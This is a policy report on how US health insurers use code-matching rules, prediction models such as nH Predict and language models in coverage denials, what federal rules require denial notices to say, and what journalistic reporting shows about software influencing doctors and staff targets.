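# Mandated reasons for automated health coverage denials, and what they show about overseeing AI decisions

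## How health insurers deny coverage and where software enters

A health insurance denial is an insurer's decision not to cover or pay for some or all of a patient's care. US law requires insurers to tell patients why they denied coverage. Insurers have long used software to sort requests and claims, and in recent years they have added statistical models and language models. The denial letter gives a reason, but it may not mention the software. Health coverage is therefore a good place to see how a legal duty to explain affects decisions made with the help of software.

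### The review process

Insurers review care at three points. Before treatment, a doctor or hospital may need the insurer's approval, or the insurer will not pay (prior authorization). During treatment, the insurer may check whether care should continue, for instance when a patient has spent two weeks in a nursing facility after a hip fracture (concurrent review). After treatment, the insurer examines the bill and decides whether and how much to pay (retrospective review). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview from a health policy research organization, calls all three "utilization review" when they concern medical necessity, though state and federal definitions differ. The timing matters to patients because a denial before surgery may prevent the surgery, while a later one leads to a dispute over the bill.

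Medical necessity is the test of whether care is appropriate for a particular patient under the plan's or Medicare's rules. The insurer judges each request against its coverage criteria, which are written clinical and contractual rules. For example, a criterion for a nursing facility stay might be that the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day. To judge medical necessity, the insurer then decides from the medical record whether the patient meets that criterion. Insurers often approve only part of a request, such as ten of fourteen therapy sessions.

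Other denials are administrative and involve no clinical judgment. The plan may exclude the service, or the doctor's office may have left out a form. Almost all the state laws on AI in coverage review concern decisions about medical necessity, so they may not cover administrative denials. The type of denial also affects who reviews the case. The usual safeguard for a denial on medical grounds is sign-off, in which a clinician approves a denial that software or other staff have proposed.

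### Kinds of coverage and their regulators

The rules that govern a denial depend on how the patient gets coverage. Many working-age Americans have a plan through an employer, and others buy their own, often through the Marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act created. Medicare is the federal program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Its members choose between traditional Medicare, which the government runs, and Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. Medicaid, a joint program of the states and the federal government, covers people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency responsible for both Medicare and Medicaid.

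| Coverage | Who reviews requests and claims | Main regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Employer plan, self-funded | The employer's plan, usually through a hired administrator | US Department of Labor |
| Employer plan bought from an insurer | The insurer | State insurance department; Department of Labor for claims and appeals rules |
| Marketplace and other individual plans | The insurer | State insurance department, with a federal floor under the Affordable Care Act |
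| Medicare Advantage | The private insurer that runs the plan | CMS |
| Traditional Medicare | CMS and its contractors | CMS |
| Medicaid | The state, or an insurer under contract to it | The state and CMS |

In a self-funded plan, the employer pays claims with its own money and typically hires an insurance company only to process them. Most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, exempts these plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects that it would also override state AI laws on claims review. A worker in Texas or California may therefore have a familiar insurer's name on their insurance card but no protection under the state's AI law.

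Medicare Advantage had about 35 million members in 2026, according to the hospital association AHA. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) explains that since the 2024 plan year, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and may consider other material only where those criteria are not fully established. The two programs differ much more in how often they require approval in advance. Virtually all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for some services, most commonly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare has required it only for a short list of services, including certain outpatient procedures, non-emergency ambulance rides and medical equipment. In January 2026, CMS lengthened that list in six states through WISeR, a pilot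 program in which technology companies review the requests.

### Three kinds of software

*Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (Rogers and Jones, 2026), written by staff of the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (MACPAC), uses a deliberately broad definition of automation. It includes technology, such as algorithms and AI, that serves to "supplement or replace human action or decision making". Programs that fit this definition work in very different ways, and some make it much harder than others to find out why a request was denied.

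The simplest programs check a claim's standard procedure and diagnosis codes against the insurer's list of pairs it will pay for. Such a program approves a claim for a knee brace when the diagnosis is a torn ligament, and rejects the claim or sets it aside when the diagnosis is asthma. It does not learn from data, and anyone who has the list can see why a claim failed and whether a different code would have passed. PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna, works this way. Simple automation can still produce many denials. The Department of Labor brought a case against a large claims administrator, alleging that it automatically denied claims in bulk without weighing the medical necessity of each. According to KFF, the case ended in a settlement that included a fund to compensate patients.

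A statistical prediction model compares facts about a new patient, such as age, diagnosis and ability to walk, with the records of earlier patients and produces a number. For example, nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, estimates the days of care the patient will probably need. Other models estimate the probability that a request meets the test of medical necessity. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, written by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), includes an example that an insurer gave to state regulators. Software from the vendor Cohere looks for patterns linking patients' attributes to clinicians' past decisions, and approves a request when the probability of medical necessity passes a set threshold.

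Such a number comes without a reason that a patient could dispute. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) point out that predictive models reveal little about what drives a particular approval or denial, so the result is hard to challenge as unreasonable. They also see a problem in the training data, because a model that learns from an insurer's past decisions treats past denials as correct, even the wrongful ones.

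Language models take in and produce text. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* calls them generative AI, and calls models that estimate the likelihood of an outcome predictive AI. Some insurers in the NAIC survey were using software to pull clinical facts out of scanned records for a reviewer, and some were exploring models that summarize a doctor's notes. Mello and colleagues report that tools on the market also generate recommendations and correspondence. They think AI could help insurers write clearer letters with more specific rationales, but they worry that a machine-made summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. One product could therefore influence the clinician's decision by summarizing the records, and then draft the letter that explains it.

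Insurers often run several of these programs in sequence. In the Cohere example, a doctor's office faxes a request. Software turns the fax into structured data, divides the text into blocks and extracts items such as the clinical indication for treatment. A set of rules can approve the request based on those items, and the predictive model can approve other requests. A clinician reviews the remaining requests using the same extracted items.

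Several insurers told the regulators that their vendors may automate only approvals, and that a human makes every denial. Even so, if software approves the easy requests, it determines which requests could be denied. The clinician then sees only requests that the software did not approve, and may know this when reviewing them.

Clinicians also use generative AI to prepare requests, and patients can use a program to draft an appeal letter from their records and plan documents.

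### The scale of use

The most widely quoted figure on insurers' use of AI comes from the NAIC survey, in which 78 of the 93 companies that responded (84%) were using AI or machine learning. Sixteen states conducted the survey online from November 2024 to January 2025, under their legal power to examine insurers (NAIC, 2025). Companies had to answer if they collected more than $250 million in premiums nationwide and did business in one of those states, or if they held a significant share of a market there.

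That figure covers any use of AI, including marketing and fraud detection. The numbers for coverage decisions are smaller. Among the 76 companies that sold individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. For denial, nine were using, planning or exploring it, and four had it in production. These numbers do not agree well with another table in the report, where only 18 companies list prior authorization of any kind as an area where they have AI in production. The answers are best treated as rough, and they are almost two years old.

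The survey's definitions matter even more. DeFrain and colleagues counted systems that find patterns without a programmer fixing the result in advance. They excluded fixed rules, so a code-matching list does not count as AI, however many claims it rejects. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, cautions that the count also includes generalized linear models, an old and ordinary statistical technique. The survey covered only plans that individuals, employers and students buy from insurers, not self-funded employer plans, Medicare Advantage or Medicaid. It would therefore leave out PxDx, which matches codes using fixed rules, and nH Predict, which is used for Medicare Advantage patients.

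Of the 84 companies that answered a survey question about how far the software decides by itself, 54 said that none of their algorithms ran without human intervention, and 57 said that at least some of their algorithms suggested an answer to a person who then made the decision. These replies cover all of a company's operations, not just coverage review, but they suggest that the common arrangement is for a person to decide after seeing the software's suggestion. There is less evidence on Medicaid. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, a chapter of its June 2026 report to Congress, found limited transparency into how automated tools make decisions.

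Counts of decisions are more reliable. Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, up from 49.8 million the year before, according to KFF. They denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, about three quarters of them in full. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a short list of services, completed 628,243 reviews in fiscal year 2024 and denied 22.9%.

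A denial rate can mislead because it depends on how many requests an insurer asks doctors to submit. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests, while Elevance, another large insurer, denied 4.2%. But Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth handled one, so each issued about 13 denials for every 100 members.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses data that large insurers had to post on their websites. In 2025, they denied 12% of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid plans run by insurers and 18% in Marketplace plans. (The 12% covers fewer insurers and weights them by membership, so it does not show a rise from 7.7%.) The median response to a non-urgent request took about a day. According to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With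 AI, New Data Standards* (2025), insurers told state regulators in August 2025 that new data standards and AI should let them give 80% of approvals for complete files within minutes by 2027, up from about 20% at the time. At that pace, people would have little time to read the files of patients whose requests are approved, and human review would be concentrated on the remaining requests.

### What "the reason for a denial" can mean

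In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman enters a nursing facility after breaking her hip, and a model predicts that she will need 17 days of care. On the sixteenth day, a case manager, whose supervisor tracks how closely stays match the predictions, proposes ending coverage, and a physician approves. The insurer writes to the woman that she no longer meets the requirement of needing daily skilled care, and adds that she can now walk fifty feet with a walker.

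The "reason" for a denial can mean three things. The stated reason is the rule that the denial notice cites, here the requirement of daily skilled care. The cause is the set of inputs, rules, predictions and incentives that actually produced the decision, whether or not the notice names them. In this case it may include the 17-day prediction and the supervisor's tracking. "Reason" can also refer to an account written after the decision, such as the sentence about the walker or a longer statement for an appeal.

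These can all match. Perhaps the physician read the therapy notes, concluded that the patient no longer needed daily care, and would have extended the stay if the notes had been worse. They can also differ without anyone lying. The physician may have signed because day 17 was near, and a colleague may then have looked through the record and found a true fact that fits the rule.

A faithful explanation names what drove the output, so changing the named factor would change the result. One could test the sentence about the walker by changing the woman's record to say that she cannot walk at all and leaving the rest the same. If coverage still ends on the same day, the sentence was not a faithful explanation, even though it was accurate and even if the rule did justify the denial. A faithful explanation also doesn't necessarily give a good reason, since "The model predicted 17 days" might be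 faithful but a poor ground for sending someone home.

Boilerplate is standard wording that an insurer could send unchanged to many patients, but it can still be a faithful explanation. "We do not cover this procedure for the diagnosis submitted" could go to ten thousand people, and if a code-matching rule made the decision, that sentence states the cause exactly. A language model can produce a fluent paragraph, full of details from the patient's own chart, about a decision that was based on something else. A letter's specificity is therefore weak evidence of its faithfulness, and it becomes weaker as specific text gets easier to produce.

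It is still unclear whether requiring insurers to cite a rule constrains their decisions to deny coverage or only produces explanations written afterwards. A reviewer who must name a criterion and the facts that show it isn't met may look for those facts first, and approve the request if there are none. It is just as possible that the reviewer decides as before and leaves the wording to a template, a colleague or a program.

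## What federal rules require a denial notice to say

Since 1974, federal law has required employer health plans to give specific reasons for denials, and similar duties now apply to Marketplace plans, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid. Some programs require the insurer to write down facts about the patient, while others let it wait until the patient asks for an explanation. Regulators wrote most of these rules before insurers began using prediction models and language models.

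### Employer plans

Section 503 of ERISA obliges every employee benefit plan to send written notice of a denial, "setting forth the specific reasons for such denial", in language that the member can understand. The Department of Labor quoted this provision in *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (Federal Register, 2000), the notice that introduced the current claims regulation. That regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, applies to self-funded plans as well as plans that employers buy from insurers. Its text appears as *Claims procedure* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. When a health plan denies a claim, its notice must include:

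- the specific reason or reasons for the denial;
- the plan provisions behind it;
- any further material the patient needs to supply, and why the plan needs it;
- the procedure and time limits for an appeal, and the right to sue afterwards;
- any internal rule, guideline, protocol or similar criterion that the plan relied on, or an offer to send a copy free of charge;
- for a denial on medical necessity, an explanation of the clinical judgment as it applies to the patient's circumstances, or an offer to send one free of charge.

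For internal criteria and clinical judgment, the plan can either include the information in the letter or offer to provide it on request. A letter could therefore cite the plan's medical necessity clause, mention an internal guideline, and offer to send the guideline and a clinical explanation. It would contain no medical facts about the patient, and the plan could send the same letter to thousands of people. The regulation still requires a "specific" reason, but it does not define the word. It also does not require the clinical explanation to exist when the plan makes its decision, so staff could write it weeks later if the patient asks for it.

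Plans must disclose internal criteria only if they "relied upon" them. A code-matching list like the one in PxDx fits the regulation's description of a rule or similar criterion fairly well. A prediction that one patient will need 17 days of care fits less well, because it is an estimate about a person. An instruction to end coverage close to the predicted day would be a rule, but the plan itself reports what it relied on. If a physician signed the denial after looking at the therapy notes, the plan could name only the notes and its definition of skilled care.

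A patient may learn more by asking for the file, because the plan must provide all documents "relevant" to the claim free of charge. These include anything the plan considered or generated in making the decision, even if it did not rely on it, and records showing that it followed its own safeguards for consistent decisions. Software output about the patient seems to qualify. However, this regulation requires a health plan to mention the right to these documents only in the notice that follows a failed appeal, not in the first denial notice. KFF points out that the Department of Labor has not yet said how ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review applies to AI tools, so it is unclear whether a patient could also demand information about the vendor's model.

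Under the regulation, the person who decides an appeal cannot be the one who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the original decision. For medical questions, this reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training. The plan must also have a procedure for identifying any medical experts it consulted, whether or not it relied on their advice. A patient may therefore learn which doctors advised the plan, but has no explicit right to learn the name of a program, even if the plan followed its prediction.

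Plans must explain more when they deny disability benefits, which the same regulation covers. Since April 2018, they have had to explain why they disagreed with the professionals who treated the claimant and with any experts they consulted. They must also include the internal criteria they relied on, or state that none exist, and cannot simply offer to send them. The regulation does not require plans to explain why they disagreed with the treating doctor when they deny health care, even though a prior authorization request usually rests on that doctor's recommendation. Such a requirement would be harder to meet with boilerplate, because the plan would have to respond to what a particular doctor wrote.

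Time limits also affect how much a plan can write in a denial notice. The plan has 72 hours to decide an urgent request, 15 days for other requests made before treatment, and 30 days for a bill, with some extensions allowed. If it cuts short a course of treatment it had approved, it must give notice early enough for the patient to appeal and get a decision before the treatment stops.

### Marketplace and other individual plans

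The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended ERISA's claims procedure to most other private coverage. Insurers that sell individual plans on the federal Marketplaces must generally follow it as if they were employer plans, according to CMS's proposed rule on electronic data exchange, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Interoperability Standards* (2026). CMS noted in the Federal Register (2024) that these insurers must also describe any standard they used to deny the claim. The Act also let patients with private coverage seek an external review by an organization independent of the plan.

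A model notice from CMS shows roughly how much text regulators expect. It has a box for denial codes and, below it, a space to explain the basis of the decision. The insurer fills in this space only when the codes leave something to explain, such as the meaning of a plan term. When the denial does not concern a particular claim, the explanation must make the reason clear.

A denial code may be enough to explain a denial made by matching codes, but a code for "not medically necessary" gives only the category of the decision. The patient still needs the clinical explanation, which the insurer may not provide until someone requests it.

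### Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage insurers must send written notice whenever they deny all or part of a service, item or payment, or end authorized care early. The regulation, 42 CFR 422.568, requires them to use approved language, state the specific reasons for the denial and explain how to appeal. If an insurer doesn't give notice in time, that failure counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal.

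Most of the approved notice is fixed text, but the insurer writes its reasons in a free-text field headed "Why did we deny your request?" CMS's *Form Instructions for the Notice of Denial of Medical Coverage (or Payment)* call for "a specific and detailed explanation" there, with a description of the Medicare rule or plan policy behind the denial. The insurer must also specify what information it would need to approve coverage.

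This is stricter than the ERISA rule, because the insurer cannot wait for the patient to ask before explaining the denial. The instructions do not expressly require clinical facts about the patient, although it would be hard to explain a medical necessity denial in detail without any. CMS estimates that completing the form takes 10 minutes on average, including the time to gather the data. This suggests that CMS expects a short text drawn from work the insurer has already done, although the figure is a paperwork estimate and not a measurement of how long insurers spend.

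A separate rule requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. CMS explained in the Federal Register that the reviewer must have expertise in the relevant field and know Medicare's coverage criteria. The insurer does not have to name the reviewer in the notice.

### When coverage of a nursing stay ends

Medicare uses a different pair of documents when an insurer stops paying for nursing facility care, home health care, or outpatient rehabilitation. The facility or agency first gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, with the date coverage will end and instructions for a fast appeal. According to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, the patient receives a Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage only after requesting that appeal. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent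 reviewer under contract to CMS.

Patients therefore have to appeal quickly, before they receive the full reasons for the decision. The deadline is typically noon on the day before coverage ends, according to *New Year, New NOMNC and DENC Forms* from LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers. Since 2025, patients who miss the deadline can still go to the independent reviewer, and those who have already left the facility can still appeal. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), a legal advocacy group, argues that too few people appeal denials of care. Patients who do not appeal the end of a nursing stay never receive the detailed explanation.

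The detailed explanation requires more of the insurer than the ordinary denial notice does. Under 42 CFR 422.626, in FindLaw's copy, the insurer must explain specifically and in detail why coverage is ending. It must also provide the Medicare rule or information on how to get a copy, any plan policy or rationale behind the decision, and enough facts about the patient to show how the rule applies. Under CMS's *Notice Instructions for the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage*, these facts should describe the patient's current functioning and progress. CMS estimates that the explanation takes an average of 1.25 hours to prepare, more than seven times its estimate for the ordinary notice.

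In the hypothetical case of the 82-year-old woman with a broken hip, the sentence about walking fifty feet would go into this second document. The insurer must send it by the close of business on the day the reviewer reports the appeal, so someone may write it under a tight deadline, after the decision to end coverage. It is less clear whether the 17-day prediction belongs in the document. The regulation requires the "rationale upon which the termination decision was based", which could include the prediction if the insurer based its decision on it. CMS's form has narrower prompts about the patient's condition, Medicare's guidelines and the plan's policy. An insurer could answer each accurately without mentioning the prediction.

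Even so, the insurer has to defend what it writes. It bears the burden of proving that ending coverage is correct, and the reviewer must ask for the patient's views on the stated reasons. The patient can get a copy of the documents the insurer sent to the reviewer. Once the reviewer has the necessary information, it must decide by the close of business the next day, so a poorly supported explanation can cost the insurer money within days. If the reviewer finds that the termination notice was not validly delivered, coverage continues until at least two days after the patient receives valid notice.

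An insurer that loses an appeal can issue a new termination notice. LeadingAge's members described a patient who had to appeal nine times because insurers issued new notices within a day or two of losing. The Center for Medicare Advocacy cites the board chair of a nursing home association, who helped residents of his facilities appeal up to 12 times and win each time.

CMS responded with a new requirement, which insurers had to meet by April 2025. After a patient has won an appeal, any later detailed explanation during the same stay must identify the specific change in the patient's condition that justifies ending coverage. Boilerplate cannot satisfy this requirement, and an insurer would have trouble meeting it if the only thing that had changed was that a predicted date had passed. LeadingAge thinks the requirement could slow the repeat notices. But it applies only after a successful appeal,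 and the insurer still writes the explanation only once the patient has appealed again.

### Rules on criteria and algorithms

CMS has also regulated how Medicare Advantage insurers reach their decisions. The 2023 rule that tied them to traditional Medicare's coverage criteria also required them to publish any internal criteria they wrote to fill gaps, along with the supporting evidence. They had to judge medical necessity from each patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. According to CMS in the Federal Register, the same rule lets insurers use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to ensure that care is medically necessary. It also requires a committee at each insurer to review the insurer's policies every year.

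In February 2024, CMS sent insurers guidance on how the 2023 rule applies to software. Insurers may use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but according to KFF's summary, they may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances. In CMS's example, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, such as a nursing stay after a hospital discharge, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies for that level of care.

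Under this guidance, the 17-day prediction could not be the sole ground for ending the woman's coverage, but it could still influence the people who decided. An auditor would need internal records, such as the time of the reassessment and the instructions to staff, to find out how much it influenced them.

In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed going further with rules that would have required Medicare Advantage plans to adopt safeguards when using AI, to preserve equitable access to care, according to the law firm Sidley's *CMS Reverses Course on Certain Medicare Advantage and Part D Proposals* (2025). Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* identifies one of the measures as a ban on discriminating against members when using AI. The proposal also included an annual analysis of how insurers' review policies affected health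 equity.

CMS left all of this out of the final rule in April 2025. It acknowledged "the broad interest in regulation of AI" and left open the possibility of future rules, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare Advantage final rule excludes anti-obesity drug coverage under Medicare, Medicaid*. The omitted safeguards dealt with bias and unequal access, so they probably would not have changed what patients read in a denial notice.

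The final rule did strengthen notice in other ways. The Society of Gynecologic Oncology's *MA Part D Plan Year 2026 final rule summary* (2025) reports that insurers must notify providers as well as patients of coverage decisions. CMS also clarified that patients can appeal an adverse coverage decision whenever the insurer makes it, including during treatment.

### Medicaid

Medicaid's requirements depend on who makes the decision. When a state agency denies a request, it must send the patient a timely written notice that clearly states the specific reasons and the regulations that support them. The notice must be in plain language and accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. When a private insurer runs the coverage, it must send the patient a written notice with its reasons. The patient can also request the medical necessity criteria and other relevant documents free of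 charge. The insurer must also notify the doctor or other provider, though not necessarily in writing.

In these privately run plans, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a request or approve less than the provider asked for. The insurer must consult the provider where appropriate. KFF notes that the federal Medicaid regulations do not directly address automation. The word "individual" presumably rules out denials issued by software with no human involved, but the requirement does not specify how much work the human must do. A clinician with the right expertise could approve a program's proposed denials without reading the records closely.

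States can fill some of these gaps through their contracts with insurers, for instance by requiring insurers to disclose their use of AI in prior authorization. In May 2026, KFF reported that MACPAC had issued draft recommendations on automation. MACPAC only advises Congress, so its recommendations alone do not change what an insurer must put in a notice.

### The "specific reason" rule

Since January 2026, many insurers have also had to give the provider a specific reason when they deny prior authorization. This requirement comes from CMS-0057-F, a rule CMS published in February 2024. The rule covers Medicare Advantage insurers, state Medicaid and children's health insurance programs, the insurers that run plans for those state programs, and insurers on the federal Marketplaces. It does not cover employer plans or prior authorization for drugs. The earlier duties to notify patients remain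 in place.

CMS wanted to reduce confusion among doctors, who often could not tell after a denial whether to send more documents, appeal or choose another treatment. Insurers were sending denials by mail, fax, web portal and electronic message, some with a standard industry code and others with their own codes or text.

Some of those who commented on the proposal asked CMS to define "specific reason". CMS declined to put a definition in the regulation, on the ground that this and related terms were "clear, frequently used in many contexts, and commonly used". In the preamble, it listed things that a specific reason "could include":

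- the plan provisions behind the denial;
- a citation to the coverage criteria, or information about them;
- an account of how the documentation failed to support the plan of care;
- a narrative explanation of why the service was not necessary;
- a statement that the patient had already received a similar service or item.

None of these is compulsory, but CMS does require that the provider be able to understand why the insurer denied the request and what to do next. A code from a standard list is not enough if it doesn't give the provider that information.

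The test is useful to doctors, but an insurer can pass it without giving a faithful explanation. Suppose a model gives a request a low score, and a reviewer then notices that two weeks of therapy notes are missing. The insurer can write that it needs the notes, and the doctor will know what to send. But if the insurer would have denied the request even with the notes, their absence did not cause the denial. The doctor may find this out only after sending them and getting a second denial for a different reason.

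Several other organizations and individuals wanted more detailed notices that gave the clinical rationale and the patient-specific evidence, including which criteria the patient did not meet. One commenter wanted each decision to state whether the insurer had made it automatically, whether it had used AI or other statistical methods, and whether a human was involved, with that person's name and credentials. The same commenter called for public access to the algorithms so that outsiders could examine them for bias.

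CMS replied that the rule did not cover how insurers make prior authorization decisions, including with AI. It added that decisions involving AI must still meet the existing clinical requirements and the new duty to give a specific reason. Insurers that use a model must therefore meet the same standard as those that don't, but they do not have to disclose the model.

Supporters of the rule hoped it would reduce arbitrary denials and improve communication. CMS responded by agreeing only that the rule could improve communication. Having to write a usable reason might still discourage insurers from issuing denials they cannot justify, but CMS did not base its argument for the rule on that effect.

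From January 2027, the insurers' prior authorization systems must also be able to electronically send the provider a specific reason for a denial, according to a CMS fact sheet (2024). In April 2026, CMS proposed extending electronic prior authorization to drugs from October 2027. Both steps would make it easier to collect and compare large numbers of stated reasons, though the messages would still contain only what the insurer chose to report.

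### The software's role

None of these federal rules requires an insurer to tell the patient or the provider what part software played in a denial. The rules for employer plans come closest in practice, because they let a patient request documents the plan generated while making its decision. That right mainly helps people who already suspect that there are relevant documents to request.

The wording of one federal form has come closer to covering automated tools. Older CMS instructions for plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid called for the denial letter to include the policies "or assessment tools used to support the decision". That phrase could have meant a program that scores patients, or a questionnaire that a nurse fills in. The corresponding sentence in a later CMS template lists federal or state law and the member handbook, and no longer mentions assessment tools.

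Under the federal rules, an insurer can send a compliant denial notice without mentioning that it used software, as the last column of the table shows. Some states, however, require insurers to disclose their use of AI.

| Notice | Rule cited | Patient-specific facts | Criteria on request | Named reviewer | Software's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer plan | Yes | For medical necessity, in the notice or on request | Yes | Medical experts consulted, through the appeal process | No |
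| Marketplace and other individual plans | Yes, with the standard used | Same as employer plans | Yes | Same as employer plans | No |
| Medicare Advantage denial | Yes | Detailed explanation, but facts not expressly required | Insurer must publish its internal criteria | No | No |
| Medicare Advantage, detailed explanation after an appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Medicaid, state decision | Yes | Specific reasons, but facts not expressly required | Not in the notice rule | No | No |
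| Medicaid, insurer's decision | Not expressly | Reasons, but facts not expressly required | Yes | No | No |
| CMS-0057-F reason to the provider | Optional | Optional | No | No | No |

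## How nH Predict and PxDx fed into denials

Journalists have obtained internal documents about nH Predict, which estimates the length of a nursing stay, and PxDx, Cigna's code-matching system, so outsiders know more about them than about most insurers' software. A doctor signs the denial in both cases, but how much that doctor really decides is disputed.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The company behind nH Predict, naviHealth, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Humana. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the software in a series of articles for the health news outlet STAT, based on confidential documents and interviews with former staff.

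A care coordinator, typically a nurse or therapist, first enters the patient's main diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. The coordinator then uses drop-down menus to answer questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether the patient can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients. Within minutes it produces an estimated length of stay, sometimes to a tenth of a day, and a target discharge date.

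These figures are part of a six-page report. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over the tool, lists the other estimates. They include how much the patient's abilities will improve, how much therapy and help at home the patient will need, and the risk of returning to hospital.

naviHealth has not disclosed exactly where its data came from or which kinds of patients the database includes. According to Ross and Herman, the projected stay is an average. As an illustration, suppose four similar patients stayed 10, 14, 17 and 27 days. Their average is 17 days, which is right for one of them and ten days too short for another. A model can therefore be accurate across thousands of patients and still be a poor guide to when one patient's coverage should end. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni also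 told STAT that a patient's condition can change suddenly during care, in ways that nobody can know at admission.

Past stays also reflect more than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that they depend on whether patients have family support, an accessible home and money to pay for more care. The database covers other Medicare Advantage members, according to a naviHealth spokesperson, so some of the stays in it may have ended because an insurer stopped paying. The company could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study that compared its predicted discharge dates with what happened to patients.

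### From the prediction to the notice

Former employees told Ross and Herman that staff first ran nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, to gauge what kind of care the patient would need, and ran it again when the patient arrived at the nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used it for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, and that its doctors never relied on it to refuse admission.

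Once the patient is in the facility, the prediction helps the coordinator choose a date for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary. UnitedHealth confirms this but says coordinators are responsible for the schedule and use their own clinical judgment. Coordinators cannot deny care. At the review, they collect the facility's records and either authorize more days or refer the case to a medical director, a physician who works for naviHealth.

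The medical director then decides whether to end coverage. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict. They go through eight to twelve weeks of training. In early 2026 naviHealth had about 122 medical directors and about 2,000 coordinators, but these figures don't measure how long a doctor spends on a case.

If the doctor ends coverage, the patient receives the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, and gets the detailed explanation only after appealing. naviHealth told coordinators, in a training document that Ross and Herman obtained, to discuss the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a denial would not leave patients "surprised", and to raise it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Staff were thus planning for a denial near the predicted date before any doctor had reviewed whether the patient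 still qualified.

Even by UnitedHealth's account, then, the prediction influences when someone reviews whether coverage should end. For a patient who is recovering slowly, an early review creates an early chance of denial, although the doctor could find that the patient still needs daily skilled care and approve more days.

There is some evidence that the prediction also influenced the doctors. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer issued the denial two days later. She could not dress herself or push a walker without help, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

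The Walter case is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's statement that it does not use the tool to make coverage determinations. But her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare, and the denial came almost a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. One case also cannot show how often doctors used predictions this way.

Internal messages from 2021, after the purchase, show that coordinators in at least two states complained that doctors were ending coverage for patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care, when the algorithm indicated that they could go home. A supervisor told staff that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and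 trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

In these cases, the coordinator knew the patient and had recommended more care. A doctor who may have read less of the file overruled the coordinator, even though the doctor's involvement was meant to protect patients from premature denials.

### Targets for staff

STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth measured coordinators by how closely their patients' stays matched the predictions. In 2022, coordinators were supposed to keep the total length of those stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

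The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the software predicted a combined 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. A coordinator could give one patient six extra days, but the other nine would then have to leave a combined five days early. The 2023 figure also included patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and these short stays made the target somewhat easier to meet.

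UnitedHealth says a coordinator can authorize more days without asking a doctor, so the target put pressure on the employees who could most easily extend coverage. But former coordinators said they had to request extensions from the doctors, who refused most of the requests. One former coordinator, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late.

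UnitedHealth rejected the claim that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1% target relied on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. When coordinators missed the target, supervisors would look into the reasons.

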